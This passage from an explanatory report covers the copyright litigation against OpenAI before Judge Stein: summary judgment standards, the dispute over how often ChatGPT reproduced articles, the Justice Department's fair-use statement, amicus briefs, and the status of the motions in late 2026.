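A factual dispute prevents summary judgment only if a reasonable jury could decide it for the party opposing the motion. A judge ruling on the motion can't side with whichever of two competent experts seems more convincing, but can disregard an opinion that has no data or method behind it. An expert's disagreement over something irrelevant doesn't require a trial.

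The publishers' experts reported rates close to OpenAI's, so the two sides may have no genuine dispute about how many passages the searches found. They do dispute whether the 20 million conversations are representative, and the publishers have asked the court to stop OpenAI from using them. Judge Stein's view of the law determines whether that dispute could change the outcome. He doesn't need the count if he concludes that copying whole articles for training was unfair regardless of what users received. Even doubling the count to 48 wouldn't change the result if he concludes that only widespread copying could make the training unfair.

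The count could therefore lead to a trial if the judge thinks that the frequency of copying matters and that a reasonable jury could find it was much higher than the searches suggest. The publishers would need evidence of this, such as a comparison showing that deleted conversations contained far more copied text.

Both OpenAI and the publishers have asked for summary judgment. The judge must consider each motion separately and draw reasonable inferences in favour of the side opposing it. He could find that the evidence isn't clear enough for either side and deny both motions.

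### The government's statement and the state of the motions

Three days before OpenAI filed its motion, the US Department of Justice submitted its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which argues that training is transformative and that the court should judge it separately from anything a model later produces. The statement compares training to how the writer Joan Didion, as a teenager, typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It also rejects the theory of market dilution.

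If Judge Stein adopts this approach, he can rule that the training was fair use without relying on the 24 passages. The government mentions the rarity of copying mainly when it discusses remedies, where it says a "tiny sliver of anomalous reconstructive outputs" couldn't justify massive liability for training. It cites no measurement of how small the sliver is. It cites a slide that was already on the court's docket in June 2025 as evidence of OpenAI's efforts to prevent copying.

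On 28 September, the publishers filed a 21-page response to the Justice Department's fair-use statement. They urged Judge Stein to give the statement no weight, arguing that it ignored the evidence in the case and the views of the US Copyright Office, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026). The Copyright Office had endorsed a version of the dilution theory in a May 2025 report, but the judge doesn't have to follow either agency.

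On 6 November, the judge allowed 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association are among those supporting OpenAI and Microsoft, while the News/Media Alliance and ProPublica support the plaintiffs.

The parties had filed their final briefs in the authors' case by 24 November. Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) says the court will next schedule a hearing and then decide. The news publishers' case was also awaiting a decision in November. OpenAI has asked for separate rulings on training and Browse, so Judge Stein could rule for OpenAI on one and leave the other for trial.
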